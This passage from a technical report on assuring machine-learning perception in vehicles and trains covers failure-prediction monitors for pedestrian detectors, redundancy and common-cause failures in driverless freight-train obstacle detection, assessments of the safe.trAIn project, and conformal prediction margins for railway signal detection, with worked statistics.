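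| Main weakness | Its own errors | Finds a problem only after it has occurred several times |

If a safety case claims that the monitor wrongly rejects at most one pedestrian in 1,000, the maker would expect no more than 10 wrong rejections on average in 10,000 encounters. Finding 20 would put the claim in serious doubt, because even at that rate, 20 or more would occur by chance in only about one of every 290 sets of 10,000 encounters. A fleet indicator could therefore reveal that the monitor rejects construction workers, a fault the monitor cannot detect itself.

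Wrong rejections are fairly easy to count, because the car can store every rejected patch for someone to check. Pedestrians the detector missed are harder to find. A car with SMIRK's sensors could save the recording whenever the radar reported an object on a collision course, the detector found no pedestrian and the driver braked hard. To find misses that had no consequences, the maker would still need labelled samples of ordinary driving.

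### Predicting misses instead of unfamiliar images

Newer monitors are designed to flag when a detector has missed someone. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) presents one called KGFP for YOLOv8, a later detector from the same family as SMIRK's. KGFP uses a second network, DINO, which learned general visual features from unlabelled images.

KGFP converts the detector's internal features into a list of 64 numbers, does the same with DINO's description of the whole image, and measures the angle between the two lists. A small angle means the image is probably safe, and a large one means the detector has probably missed someone. The researchers trained these conversions on about 58,000 photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. They labelled an image unsafe if the detector had missed at least one person in it.

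They set the threshold so that KGFP would wrongly flag 5% of safe images, then measured how many people the detector had found in the images KGFP accepted. They compared it with several other monitors, most of which detect unfamiliar inputs.

| Monitor | What it uses | People found, ordinary photographs | People found, unusual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accepts every image | 64.3% | 29.1% |
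| GRAM | Correlations between the detector's features | 65.4% | 29.8% |
| KNN | Distance to similar training images | 65.1% | 32.8% |
| ViM | Features outside the main patterns in training | 65.5% | 32.4% |
| DINO-MLP | DINO's features, trained on the detector's misses | 69.1% | 30.0% |
| KGFP | Detector's and DINO's features, trained on the detector's misses | 84.5% | 34.2% |

On ordinary photographs, the three monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs were hardly better than no monitor. This makes sense because a person half hidden in a crowd is easy to miss but not unusual. The result suggests that a monitor like SMIRK's would be poor at finding missed pedestrians even if it examined every image.

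The results for unusual images are averages over six groups, including cartoons, sketches and tattoos. In bad weather, the group most relevant to a car, KGFP raised the share of people found from 66.1% to 71.4%, so more than a quarter were still missing from the detector's output. The paper's conclusion gives about 85% for new kinds of images as well, but its results show 34.2%.

Zimmermann and colleagues do not report how many images KGFP flagged or what share of the misses it caught, but their figures set a lower limit on that share. The test photographs showed 10,777 people, of whom the detector found about 6,930 and missed 3,847. Even if all the people it found were in accepted images, a detection rate of 84.5% in those images means that they contained only about 1,270 of the missed people. At least two-thirds of the missed people must therefore have been in flagged images.

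This is a substantial improvement, but it is unclear how much the angle and the second network contribute to it. Replacing the angle with an ordinary classifier reduced the result by only 0.8 percentage points. The study also lacks a monitor trained on the same labels with the detector's features alone. Comparison with a simple rule that flags crowded images would also have been useful, since a detector is more likely to miss at least one person in a crowd.

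False warnings could also be a problem. At ten images a second, flagging 5% of safe images would cause a false warning every two seconds on average. The researchers have not yet measured how long KGFP takes, and running two large networks may be too slow for some vehicles.

Their review describes several other designs. Yang and colleagues predict missed objects from the detector's uncertainty, while Yatbaz and colleagues monitor the early layers of 3D detectors. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues estimate the size of the expected error instead of giving a yes-or-no warning. DECIDER, a monitor from 2024, compares images with written descriptions of each class.

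### What an assessor would still need

A safety case that relies on a monitor needs the monitor's own miss rate. If the detector misses a share m of pedestrians, and the monitor gives no warning for a share r of those misses, then the share of pedestrians missed without warning is

u = m × r

Suppose the detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the target is one in 100,000, as in the earlier ISO 21448 allocation. The monitor must then flag at least 99% of misses. KGFP's results guarantee only that it flags two-thirds of them, which would reduce the rate of unflagged misses by a factor of three when a factor of 100 is needed.

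The zero-failure bound requires 299 independent misses, each with a warning, to support a limit of 1%. In ordinary driving, the detector would need about 299,000 encounters to produce that many misses. This is almost exactly the number needed to test the complete system directly, so the monitor alone does not reduce the testing required. Testing in difficult situations is faster, but the developers must then weight the results by how often each situation occurs.

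Multiplying two separately measured error rates would be much easier, but it is valid only if the errors are independent. If glare causes a tenth of the detector's misses and also makes the monitor fail, r cannot fall below 10%, however good the monitor is otherwise. This is a serious concern for SMIRK and KGFP, which both give the monitor the same camera image as the detector. The same problem arises with two redundant detectors, as in the freight train case that follows.

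Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for such arguments at the British safety consultancy Adelard, list this common cause of failure among the reasons to doubt a monitor. They suggest giving the monitor a different type of input and its own computer, or estimating the dependence and allowing for it in the calculation. They also prefer to keep machine learning out of the monitor, because it must be more trustworthy than the component it checks. Conventional programs can measure light or temperature, but nobody has one that can reliably detect when a pedestrian has been missed.

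The assessor also needs to know how often the monitor intervenes wrongly. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a monitor that intervenes too readily can make the wider system unsafe, as SMIRK's results for the construction worker show. If the monitor can withhold braking, each wrongly rejected pedestrian is a miss, and the safety case should count it towards the same limit as other misses. If the monitor can only slow the car, a wrong intervention is usually less dangerous, though drivers behind may not expect it.

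Finally, the evidence applies only to the versions and conditions tested. KGFP learned from the misses of one detector, so if the developers retrained that detector, they would have to measure the monitor's miss rate again and probably set a new threshold. A later case tests with laser scanners whether a threshold still holds when the weather or the distance changes.

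## Obstacle detection for driverless freight trains: reaching a high integrity level with two channels

Driverless metros have run for decades, but on closed tracks that keep people and objects out. A freight train on an ordinary line may meet a fallen tree, a car on a level crossing or a person. At the highest grade of automation, GoA 4, it has no driver or other staff on board to notice them.

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) calculate how cameras could detect obstacles at SIL 3 on trains running at up to 120 km/h. They conclude that their design could already meet this requirement. The calculation holds only if the parts of the design fail independently, a condition that also applies to a detector and monitor that share a camera image.

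### One missed obstacle in ten million hours

The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. Railway engineers set a tolerable hazard rate, the highest rate at which a hazard may occur. The railway standards do not yet give a figure for driverless trains. Gleirscher and colleagues use 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 3. They consider this strict enough because a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision.

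The hazard rate depends on how often the train meets an obstacle and how often the system then misses it:

HR = λ × p

Gleirscher and colleagues set λ to two encounters a day, or 2/24 per hour, which includes times when conditions such as fog degrade the images. The system may therefore miss at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ of the obstacles, or about one in 830,000.

They assume that a single camera channel has a miss rate of 4%. They did not measure this on a railway detector but cite published results suggesting that neither neural networks nor conventional image processing currently gets below 2%. At 4%, one channel would miss an obstacle every 300 hours.

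### From one channel to six

Because a single channel falls so far short, Gleirscher and colleagues combine two in a module. Each channel has its own camera, processor board, power supply and wiring. One uses a neural network, and the other preferably uses conventional image processing but could use a differently trained network. A voter compares the results and reports an obstacle if either channel does. If the channels disagree for long, it also reports a fault.

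A module's failure rate is calculated with a continuous-time Markov chain, a model of the states a system can be in and the rates at which it moves between them. The model follows an obstacle through sensing, recognition, communication and voting, with a probability of error at each stage. The two channels' miss rates remain variables, so developers can insert measured values later. Sensor and voter faults have very little effect, and the module's miss rate is nearly the product of the two channels' rates, 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.

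Because this is still not enough, Gleirscher and colleagues combine three modules, each with different software and training, and the train brakes unless all three report a clear track.

| Design | Obstacles missed | Hazard rate per hour | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4% | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 33,000 times too high |
| One module, two channels | 0.16% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,300 times too high |
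| Three modules, six channels | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 290 times lower |

The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ for one module, but calculating from its inputs gives 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, the value in the table. Both values are far above the limit.

Two channels would be enough if each missed only one obstacle in 1,000 and their misses were independent. Together they would miss one obstacle in a million, and the hazard rate would be 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, just inside SIL 3.

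### When both channels miss the same obstacle

Suppose that a share β of each channel's misses has a cause that defeats the other channel too, such as low sun or an object that neither recognises. If each channel has a miss rate of p, both miss an obstacle with probability

p_both = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at one in 1,000 and β at 10%, the result is about one in 10,000, a hundred times worse than with independent misses. The next table shows the hazard rate per hour for different values of β. In the six-channel design, a shared cause is assumed to make all six channels fail.

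| Misses with a shared cause | Two channels, each missing 1 in 1,000 | Six channels, each missing 4% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.1% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1% | 9.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 8.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

Only the first row meets the limit of 10⁻⁷. The two-channel design can tolerate a shared cause in about one miss in 5,000, and the six-channel design in only one in 33,000. Extra channels don't reduce the misses that have a shared cause, so if these make up 10% of misses, six channels are only ten times better than one.

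Channels can also fail together without any common fault, because some obstacles are harder to see than others. Suppose 99% of obstacles are so easy that neither channel ever misses them, and each channel independently misses 10% of the rest. Each channel then misses one obstacle in 1,000 overall. Both miss 1% of the hard obstacles, or one in 10,000 of all obstacles. That is again a hundred times more than the one in a million predicted by multiplying the two channels' overall miss rates.

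### Estimating the miss rate

Testing the complete system directly would take about 2.5 million independent encounters without a miss, by the rule of three. At two encounters a day, one train would need 3,400 years. With independent channels, developers could instead test each one separately against a much higher allowable miss rate.

For the neural network, Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test based on the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to collect every type of coupon. They first divide the images that the network recognises as obstacles into classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can gradually change into the other without the network's answer ever changing. Testers then draw images at random from a large database until they have seen every class. If class i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of draws is

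E(X) = ∫₀^∞ (1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − e^(−pᵢx))) dx

With ten equally common classes, this takes about 29 draws. The testers then suppose there is one more class, which has probability p_u and consists of obstacles that the network misses. They calculate how many draws would almost certainly include an image from this class. If they draw that many and find none, they conclude that no such class exists, or at least none that common.

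This test needs at least as many images as simply counting misses, although Gleirscher and colleagues prefer it because counting takes too many when errors are rare. By the zero-failure bound, ruling out a missed class that makes up 0.1% of obstacles takes 2,995 independent images. The classes may still help developers see which kinds of obstacle their tests have covered.

If the database contains no overturned trailers, for example, no number of draws will reveal that the network overlooks them.

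### Do different detectors fail independently?

Separate cameras and power supplies protect well against hardware faults. For bad weather, Gleirscher and colleagues rely on the sensors to detect when visibility is too poor. Dense fog produces a series of identical images without shapes, and a snowstorm looks like white noise, so at least one channel should report a fault and stop the train. Thin fog is harder to detect because nearby objects remain visible while a person far down the track fades from every camera's view.

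The two channels might still judge images in similar ways. To check this, Gleirscher and colleagues find the pixels essential to each channel's answer over a long series of images, then use a chi-squared test to check whether the two channels' pixels are statistically related. If the test finds a relationship, the developers retrain the network or change its structure.

This is a poor test of whether the misses are independent. Two good detectors should both use pixels on the obstacle, so their essential pixels will often overlap even if they rarely miss the same things. Conversely, one channel might recognise a car by its wheels and the other by its windscreen, and a snowdrift could hide both. A chi-squared test also assumes independence and rejects it only on strong evidence, so passing the test does not prove independence.

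A more direct test would show both channels the same obstacles and count how often both miss. With 10,000 different obstacles and a miss rate of 4% each, independent channels would both miss about 16. If 10% of each channel's misses had a shared cause, both would miss about 53, and testers would easily notice the difference. But if each channel missed only one obstacle in 1,000, the expected number of joint misses would be 0.01 for independent channels and one with the shared cause, so the test could easily end without a joint miss in either case.

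Gleirscher and colleagues report no such count, so their calculation doesn't show how often real detectors miss the same obstacle. Separately trained networks would probably do so more often than chance would predict. Developers of railway detectors have few recordings to choose from, and when networks are trained on the same recordings, the same unusual objects will be missing from their training. The preferred design, which pairs a network with conventional image processing, should reduce this problem. Adding radar or a laser scanner, which Gleirscher and colleagues suggest as a further improvement, should also help with darkness and glare.

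### The price in false stops

If any channel can stop the train, each additional channel adds false alarms. Suppose each channel falsely reports an obstacle once in 100 hours, and no two do so at the same time. Two channels would then cause a false stop every 50 hours and six channels about every 17 hours, so a fleet of 100 trains with six channels each would make six false stops an hour. Even a rate of one false alarm per channel in 100 hours requires a very good detector, because at ten images a second it means one false alarm in 3.6 million images.

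*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) describes a simulated train that used an AI to detect railway signals, with no further checks on the AI's output. The train was 100% safe but made no progress, because it always stopped for a stop signal that wasn't there.

Developers can instead require several channels to agree before the train brakes. The next table compares the options, assuming that the channels err independently and that each misses 4% of obstacles and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of clear scenes.

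| Rule for braking | Obstacles missed | False alarms in clear scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 4% | 0.1% |
| Either of two channels | 0.16% | 0.2% |
| Both of two channels | 7.8% | 0.0001% |
| At least two of three channels | 0.47% | 0.0003% |

Two out of three looks like the best compromise, but it would need far better channels to reach SIL 3. Shared errors would also increase false alarms in the last two rows, for instance if every camera registered a shadow on the track as an object.

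### A regional train with a 1% target

The German project safe.trAIn (January 2022 to March 2025) brought a similar idea closer to practice. Siemens led a group of 16 partners that developed a prototype detection system for a driverless regional train and a concept for its safety case. The system had to detect people on the track and large obstacles that could injure passengers.

*Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, the final report by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß for Siemens Mobility, explains that regional trains meet dangerous obstacles less than once a year. The project therefore set a limit per encounter instead of per hour, allowing the system to miss up to 1% of obstacles. The report equates this limit with SIL 2. In the SIL table, 1% is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2 for functions needed less than once a year.

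The freight train may miss only one obstacle in 830,000, so its limit is about 8,000 times stricter than the other team's limit of one in 100. Most of the gap comes from the assumed number of encounters. If the freight train ran around the clock and met one obstacle a year instead of two a day, the same hourly limit would allow one miss in about 1,100 encounters. The remaining factor of 11 is a real difference in how much risk the two teams accept. A target per encounter is also a poor measure of total harm. If 1,000 trains each met one obstacle a year and missed 1% of them, they would miss ten obstacles a year in total.

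The 1% target comes from a risk analysis and a comparison with human drivers. Zeller's keynote talk *safe.trAIn* (2025) summarises the aim as "overall as good as driver". Meller and colleagues cite a 1993 thesis that put the probability of a driver's error at 1%. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, write that EU railway law allows simplified approval of a computer vision system with functions and interfaces similar to those of the driver it replaces. They note that few measurements of how well drivers detect obstacles have been published, and they released 711 from controlled experiments to help fill this gap. The measurements record drivers' reaction times and their distance from obstacles of different sizes and contrasts. Such data would be a much firmer basis for the target than the 1993 figure.

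Testing a 1% limit is feasible, since it takes only 299 independent encounters without a miss. The project filmed approaches to dummies of people and cars at a railway site in Berlin and added synthetic images, but repeated runs at one site are not independent encounters. In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) acknowledge that the project could not show that it had under control the gap between synthetic and real images, rare and difficult situations, or changes in the data over time. The project did not address how to show that the model's uncertainty was under control.

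### What the assessors concluded

Three TÜV companies belonged to the project and assessed its safety case as an exercise, not for an actual approval. Meller and colleagues report that the assessors found the general approach plausible, with reservations because the system was a prototype, but the assessors were more critical in their own reports.

TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* states that the system did not reach the required detection range of 600 metres. A train that brakes at 1 m/s² needs about 560 metres to stop from 120 km/h, and a freight train that brakes half as hard needs 1.1 kilometres. A detector that recognises every obstacle at 300 metres could therefore have a very low miss rate and still not prevent a collision. Gleirscher and colleagues count only obstacles within the detection range, so their hazard rate does not cover this problem.

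In the *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* for TÜV Rheinland, Röhrig (2025) found that the system did not yet detect obstacles well enough for its intended use and that the safety case was not convincing in many respects. These included the choice of acceptance criteria and thresholds, and whether the tests were representative and statistically significant. Röhrig also criticised the use of heat maps, which show the parts of an image that influenced a network, because interpreting them is highly subjective.

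Röhrig's findings on redundancy bear directly on the freight-train argument. The safe.trAIn architecture combined cameras with laser scanners, and AI with conventional detectors. Meller and colleagues describe these different paths as a core principle of the design, and the developers built a prototype that merged data from several sensors. But Röhrig writes that the project considered dissimilar paths without implementing them, and that it remained unclear whether combining the components improved overall performance. If a team cannot show that combining components helps, it is far from showing that their miss rates can be multiplied.

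Röhrig still considers the method promising if developers apply it more thoroughly. The project added a section on the uncertainties of trained models, which the assessors called "section 2½", to the usual railway safety report. It especially covers dangerous errors that testers have found but developers cannot fix without risking new ones elsewhere. The addition is sensible because a conventional safety report has no natural place for a known error that remains in the product.

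### Railway standards and slower trains

EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, does not recommend AI at any level from SIL 1 to SIL 4. Röhrig explains that a developer can depart from this by justifying it for the specific application, but must then prove that the chosen measures are effective enough for the required level. Gleirscher and colleagues point out that EN 50129, the standard for safety-related signalling electronics, accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, so it does not allow a developer to multiply the miss rates of two trained models. They propose using UL 4600 for this part of the safety case instead.

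In September 2025, Röhrig knew of no obstacle detection system that fully replaced the driver, and of no significant progress elsewhere on AI for safety-critical railway functions. Developers have meanwhile turned to an easier task. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, a German rail digitalisation programme, the AutomatedTrain project is equipping two prototype trains for driverless shunting and parking. The trains carry no passengers and run at no more than 40 km/h. At that speed, a train braking at 1 m/s² stops in about 62 metres, so its detector needs only about a tenth of the range that safe.trAIn required. The project planned to present its results at the InnoTrans trade fair in 2026. It aims to demonstrate that the technology works, but an assessor would still need evidence of how often the detector misses an obstacle.

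## Railway signals: boxes with a statistical guarantee

A driverless train must also obey the signals beside the track. On French high-speed lines, signals already appear inside the cab, but equipping the whole network this way would cost too much. On secondary lines, drivers still read the trackside lamps, and a trained detector could help them. It would draw a box around each signal in the camera image and pass that part of the image to a second program, which identifies the signal. If the box cuts off the lit lamp, the second program cannot identify the signal.

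In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) enlarged a detector's boxes so that they contained the whole signal at a chosen rate. Their method, conformal prediction, works with any detector and requires no assumptions about the shape of its error distribution. The guarantee holds for small samples as well as large ones. However, it holds only on average, and in its simplest form it excludes signals the detector missed.

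### From a hundred errors to a margin

Split conformal prediction, the version used in the railway studies, starts with n objects that the detector has found but that played no part in its training. It has three steps:

1. Compare each predicted box with the true one and record the excess, the number of pixels by which the true box sticks out on its worst side.
2. Sort the n excesses and take the k-th smallest as the margin.
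3. Enlarge every later box by this margin on all sides.

The rank k depends on the accepted error rate a, with the result rounded up:

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉

Here is the first step for one signal, with positions in pixels from the top left corner of the image.

| Edge | Predicted | True | True box sticks out by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 400 | 397 | 3 |
| Top | 200 | 192 | 8 |
| Right | 420 | 422 | 2 |
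| Bottom | 250 | 249 | −1 |

The excess is 8 pixels. With 100 such signals and an accepted error rate of 10%, (n + 1)(1 − a) is 90.9, which rounds up to 91, so the margin is the 91st smallest excess. If that is 12 pixels, adding it on every side enlarges the predicted box from 20 × 50 to 44 × 74 pixels, more than three times its original area.

The guarantee follows from ranking a new signal's excess together with the 100 from calibration. If the signals are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution, the new excess is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 101. The enlarged box contains the signal whenever that rank is 91 or lower, so the probability is at least 91/101, or 90.1%. Using the 90th value would give only 89.1%, which is why the formula uses n + 1.

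Nothing in this argument depends on how good the detector is. A poor detector simply gets a wide margin.

### French signals, as seen from the cab

For the first study, Andéol and his co-authors took 1,395 images from cab videos of 25 French railway lines and labelled 2,382 signals by hand. They used 300 images for choosing a detector, 700 for calibration and 395 for testing. The best detector, DiffusionDet, starts from random boxes and refines them. It had an average precision of 0.84 when a box needed an IoU of only 0.3 to count as correct.

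Even so, only 10.6% of the signals it detected lay entirely inside their boxes. With an accepted error rate of 10%, adding fixed margins in pixels raised this to 92.1%, and adding margins proportional to the size of the box raised it to 89.4%. The proportional margins made the average box 2.26 times as large. The 89.4% result is consistent with the guarantee, which holds on average, so a single test can fall slightly below 90%.

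The first study gave each side of the box its own margin. Since a box fails if any side fails, each side may use only a quarter of the accepted error rate, a rule known as the Bonferroni correction. With 100 signals, the margin for each side is then the 99th smallest excess instead of the 91st. This is safe, but the margins are often larger than necessary because several sides tend to fail on the same box.

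In *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) switched to the worst side, as in the worked example. With DiffusionDet and fixed pixel margins, this enlarged the sides of the boxes by a factor of 1.53 instead of 1.88. This second study was also larger, covering three detectors and 3,414 images from 41 railway lines. When it used the worst side, its enlarged boxes contained between 92% and 99% of the detected signals.

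These percentages count only the signals that the detector finds. If a detector finds 60 of 100 signals and its enlarged boxes fully contain 54 of those, it meets the 90% target, but the second program receives a complete signal in only 54 of the 100 cases.

### Counting the signals that the detector missed

The second study also used conformal risk control, a more general method from *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022). This method uses a number called the loss to measure how bad the result is for one image, instead of checking whether a box contains its object. The loss can be the share of signals that the boxes fail to cover, so a signal without any box counts as a failure.

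The developers choose a setting that makes the output more or less cautious, such as the margin or the score threshold. For each value they measure the average loss R on n calibration images. They then take the least cautious value that satisfies

(n / (n + 1)) × R + B / (n + 1) ≤ a

where B is the largest possible loss, here 1. This amounts to adding one imaginary image on which everything goes wrong. The next table applies the rule to made-up results for 100 images, with a limit of 10%.

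| Score threshold | Signals missed in calibration | With the imaginary image | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.0% | 14.9% | No |
| 0.3 | 9.5% | 10.4% | No |
| 0.2 | 8.0% | 8.9% | Yes |
| 0.1 | 5.0% | 5.9% | Yes |

The developers would choose 0.2. A threshold of 0.3 fails although its measured miss rate is below 10%, because the sample is small.

The proof resembles the one for boxes. The loss on the next real image cannot exceed the loss assumed for the imaginary one, so the average loss over all n + 1 images stays within the limit. Because the images are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss is within the limit too. Strictly, the argument compares the chosen setting with the one the developers would have chosen if they had known all n + 1 images. The chosen setting is at least as cautious, so the argument works only if more caution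 never increases the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition the true loss can be far above the limit.

Split conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 if the box fails and 0 otherwise.

The railway study kept the score threshold at 0.3 and adjusted only the margin. The table shows how many times longer the sides of a box became with proportional margins. In the last two columns, an average of 10% of the signals in an image may be incompletely covered, or 10% of their area may be uncovered.

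| Detector | Average precision | Detected signals only | Whole signals, misses included | Signal area, misses included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m, as supplied | 0.23 | 1.45 | Impossible | Impossible |
| DETR, as supplied | 0.29 | 1.68 | Impossible | Impossible |
| YOLOv5m, retrained on signals | 0.36 | 1.35 | 13.92 | 13.22 |
| DETR, retrained on signals | 0.42 | 1.70 | 2.75 | 2.05 |
| DiffusionDet, as supplied | 0.45 | 1.53 | 2.49 | 1.57 |

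YOLOv5m reported few signals but located those accurately, so it needed the smallest margins when only detected signals counted. It needed by far the largest margins when missed signals also counted, so a buyer who saw only the figures for detected signals would choose the wrong detector.

No margin could satisfy the limit for the first two detectors. They output no box in too many images with signals, and a margin can only enlarge an existing box. Andéol and colleagues conclude that the method cannot replace careful training.

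They also tested a stricter loss, which required that in 90% of images the boxes completely cover at least three-quarters of the signals. DiffusionDet's boxes then grew to 9.7 times their original width and height, so a box of 20 × 50 pixels would become 194 × 485 in an image of 1,280 × 720. The team calls such boxes unusable in practice.

Another weakness of these losses appears when boxes are very large, because the losses accept any predicted box that covers the signal. An enlarged box around one signal may also cover a neighbour that the detector missed. That satisfies the limit, but the second program still has no indication that there are two signals.

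### Adjusting the score threshold as well

A detector with a fixed score threshold may discard a correct box just because its score is low. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) therefore calibrates the threshold first, then the margin and a set of possible classes for each box. This is difficult because all three settings come from the same calibration data, and the last two depend on the first. To solve this, the researchers calculate two thresholds, a more cautious one for operation and a less cautious one for calibrating the margin and the classes.

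The first step only ensures that the detector keeps enough boxes. An image with three pedestrians would pass this step even if the detector kept three boxes around lamp posts instead. The second step compares positions, so it would count the three pedestrians as uncovered.

The team tested the method on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, using 2,500 images for calibration and another 2,500 for testing. With DETR and limits of 5% each for position and class, the method kept 19 to 26 boxes per image, depending on the loss used in the first step. COCO images have about seven labelled objects on average, so most of those boxes were superfluous. The boxes grew by a factor of 1.06 when the position limit applied to the uncovered area, and by a factor of 1.58 when it applied to whole objects.

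These are the best results for each loss. Other choices led to boxes as large as the image or sets with dozens of classes. The rule for pairing predicted and true boxes mattered most. With a common rule based on overlap, the boxes' sides grew 29-fold and the average set contained 47 classes.

In the same study, at looser limits, YOLOv8 kept fewer boxes than DETR but needed much larger margins. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* repeated the experiment with the published code and obtained smaller margins than the original paper. According to the replication, the most likely cause is how the code rescales boxes when it processes several images together. If so, the guarantee still held, because the error affected calibration and test images alike, but the boxes were larger than necessary.

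None of these methods limits false alarms. Lowering the threshold never increases misses, as the proof requires, but it adds correct and false boxes in no fixed proportion. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* measured false alarms under a 20% limit on missed objects, with a separate threshold for each condition. The detector produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image in photographs of traffic in bad weather, and 43 to 117 in night scenes from another driving dataset. Another part of the system would have to filter them out.

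*Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (Bao, Min and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of boxes needed by using a better calibration target. Its method keeps only the highest-scoring boxes in each image and requires that, for 90% of objects, a kept box of the right class cover at least 60% of the object. The method calibrates this requirement directly, whereas ordinary calibration bounds the detector's error for every possible number of kept boxes at once, which is stricter than necessary. On COCO images of people, vehicles and traffic equipment, the method's two versions kept an average of 12 and 17 boxes per image, compared with 83 and 50 for the corresponding ordinary calibrations. All four met the 90% target.

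The next table compares what the guarantees cover.

| Method | Do missed objects count? | What may fail | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box margins in the larger railway study, Andéol and colleagues | No | 10% of detected signals | Sides 1.35 to 1.70 times as long |
| Image-level margins in the same study | Yes | 10% of signals | Sides 2.5 to 13.9 times as long, and impossible for two detectors |
| Sequential calibration with DETR, Andéol and colleagues | Yes | 5% of object area | 19 to 26 boxes per image |
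| A threshold for each condition, *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* | Yes | 20% of objects | 1.6 to 117 false alarms per image |
| Shortened lists, Bao and colleagues | Yes | 10% of objects | 12 to 17 boxes per image |

Developers can leave out boxes if a machine only needs to detect that something is there. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* controls the miss rate of a single alarm for the whole image. A train that must stop for any obstacle could use the same approach.

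### One in a million takes a million examples

All of these limits lie between 5% and 20%, far above what a safety function normally needs. The formula for conformal risk control shows why nobody can simply choose a lower one. Even if the detector makes no errors in calibration, the imaginary image remains, and the condition becomes

B / (n + 1) ≤ a, or n ≥ B / a − 1

With a largest loss of 1, this gives the following minimum numbers of calibration examples.

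| Limit | Where it comes from | Examples needed without any error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Railway signal studies | 9 |
| 1% | Obstacles for the safe.trAIn regional train | 99 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Illustrative target for missed pedestrians | 99,999 |
| 1 in 830,000 | Obstacles for the freight train | About 830,000 |
| 1 in a million | | 999,999 |

A single complete failure in calibration doubles the number. With too few examples, no setting satisfies the condition, and the method uses the most cautious one available, such as a box that fills the image.

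The zero-failure bound would require about three million examples to show a failure rate below one in a million at 95% confidence. Conformal methods need only a third as many because their guarantee is weaker, holding on average over many possible calibration sets. A detector developer would need a far larger reduction, by a factor of a thousand. Andéol and colleagues think conformal prediction alone is unlikely to reach low enough risk levels.

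### What the average includes

The proof for the box margin treats both the new signal and the 100 calibration signals as random, but a railway has only one calibration set. If its signals happen to be easy, the margin will be too small for as long as the railway uses it. If signals are independent, true coverage is below 90% for about 45% of calibration sets of 100 signals, and below 85% for about one set in 18. With 1,000 signals, coverage typically differs from its average by only one percentage point.

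Angelopoulos and colleagues observed this variation in practice. They randomly split a collection of medical images 1,000 times. Each time, they used 1,000 images to set a 10% limit on the missed part of a growth in the gut. The average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, some of which came from the choice of test images.

An assessor may reasonably want confidence in the specific margin the train will use. With 100 signals, the developers could take the 96th smallest excess instead of the 91st and be at least 95% confident that this margin covers 90% of future signals. Learn then Test, a method in the next case, gives this stronger kind of guarantee.

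The coverage is also an average over conditions. If 80% of signals appear by day and the rest at night, boxes that contain 95% of the daytime signals and only 70% of the night-time ones still reach 90% overall. Andéol and colleagues explain that no method can guarantee coverage for every individual image without further assumptions. Developers can calibrate day and night separately, but this takes more data, as do separate targets for dry weather and rain.

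The choice of independent unit also matters for the railway images. The larger study selected images using detections at least five seconds apart, so the same signal would rarely appear twice. But images from one journey still share the weather, the light and the camera. If some are in the calibration set and others in the test set, the test measures how well the margin works on familiar lines. A railway that wants a guarantee for a new line should treat each line as one independent unit. With 41 lines, the lowest error limit it could set is 1 in 42, or 2.4%, even if none of those lines had any errors.

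Images without a signal count as a loss of zero, which makes the image-level results look better. There must be many such images, since the average is about one signal per image and some images contain several. If a third of the images had no signal, an average loss of 10% over all images would mean an average of 15% over those with at least one signal.

The researchers also ran a detector over the videos with a low score threshold and kept only the images in which it reported something. They then labelled every visible signal in those images by hand, including those the detector had missed. If the detector missed a signal and reported nothing else in the image, that signal was left out. The hardest signals are therefore probably under-represented, and no calibration can correct for signals missing from its data.

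### Ensembles and Bayesian estimates

Researchers had several ways to estimate a detector's uncertainty before conformal prediction became popular. Deep ensembles use the disagreement among several separately trained detectors as a measure of uncertainty. Bayesian methods assign a probability distribution to the network's weights instead of fixed values. Developers can't calculate this distribution exactly for a large network, so they approximate it. In Monte Carlo dropout, for example, they run the same network many times with random parts switched off each time.

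These estimates have an advantage over a fixed margin because they vary from one object to the next. Five detectors may agree closely on a nearby signal but disagree about one that is half hidden by leaves, while a fixed margin would be the same for both.

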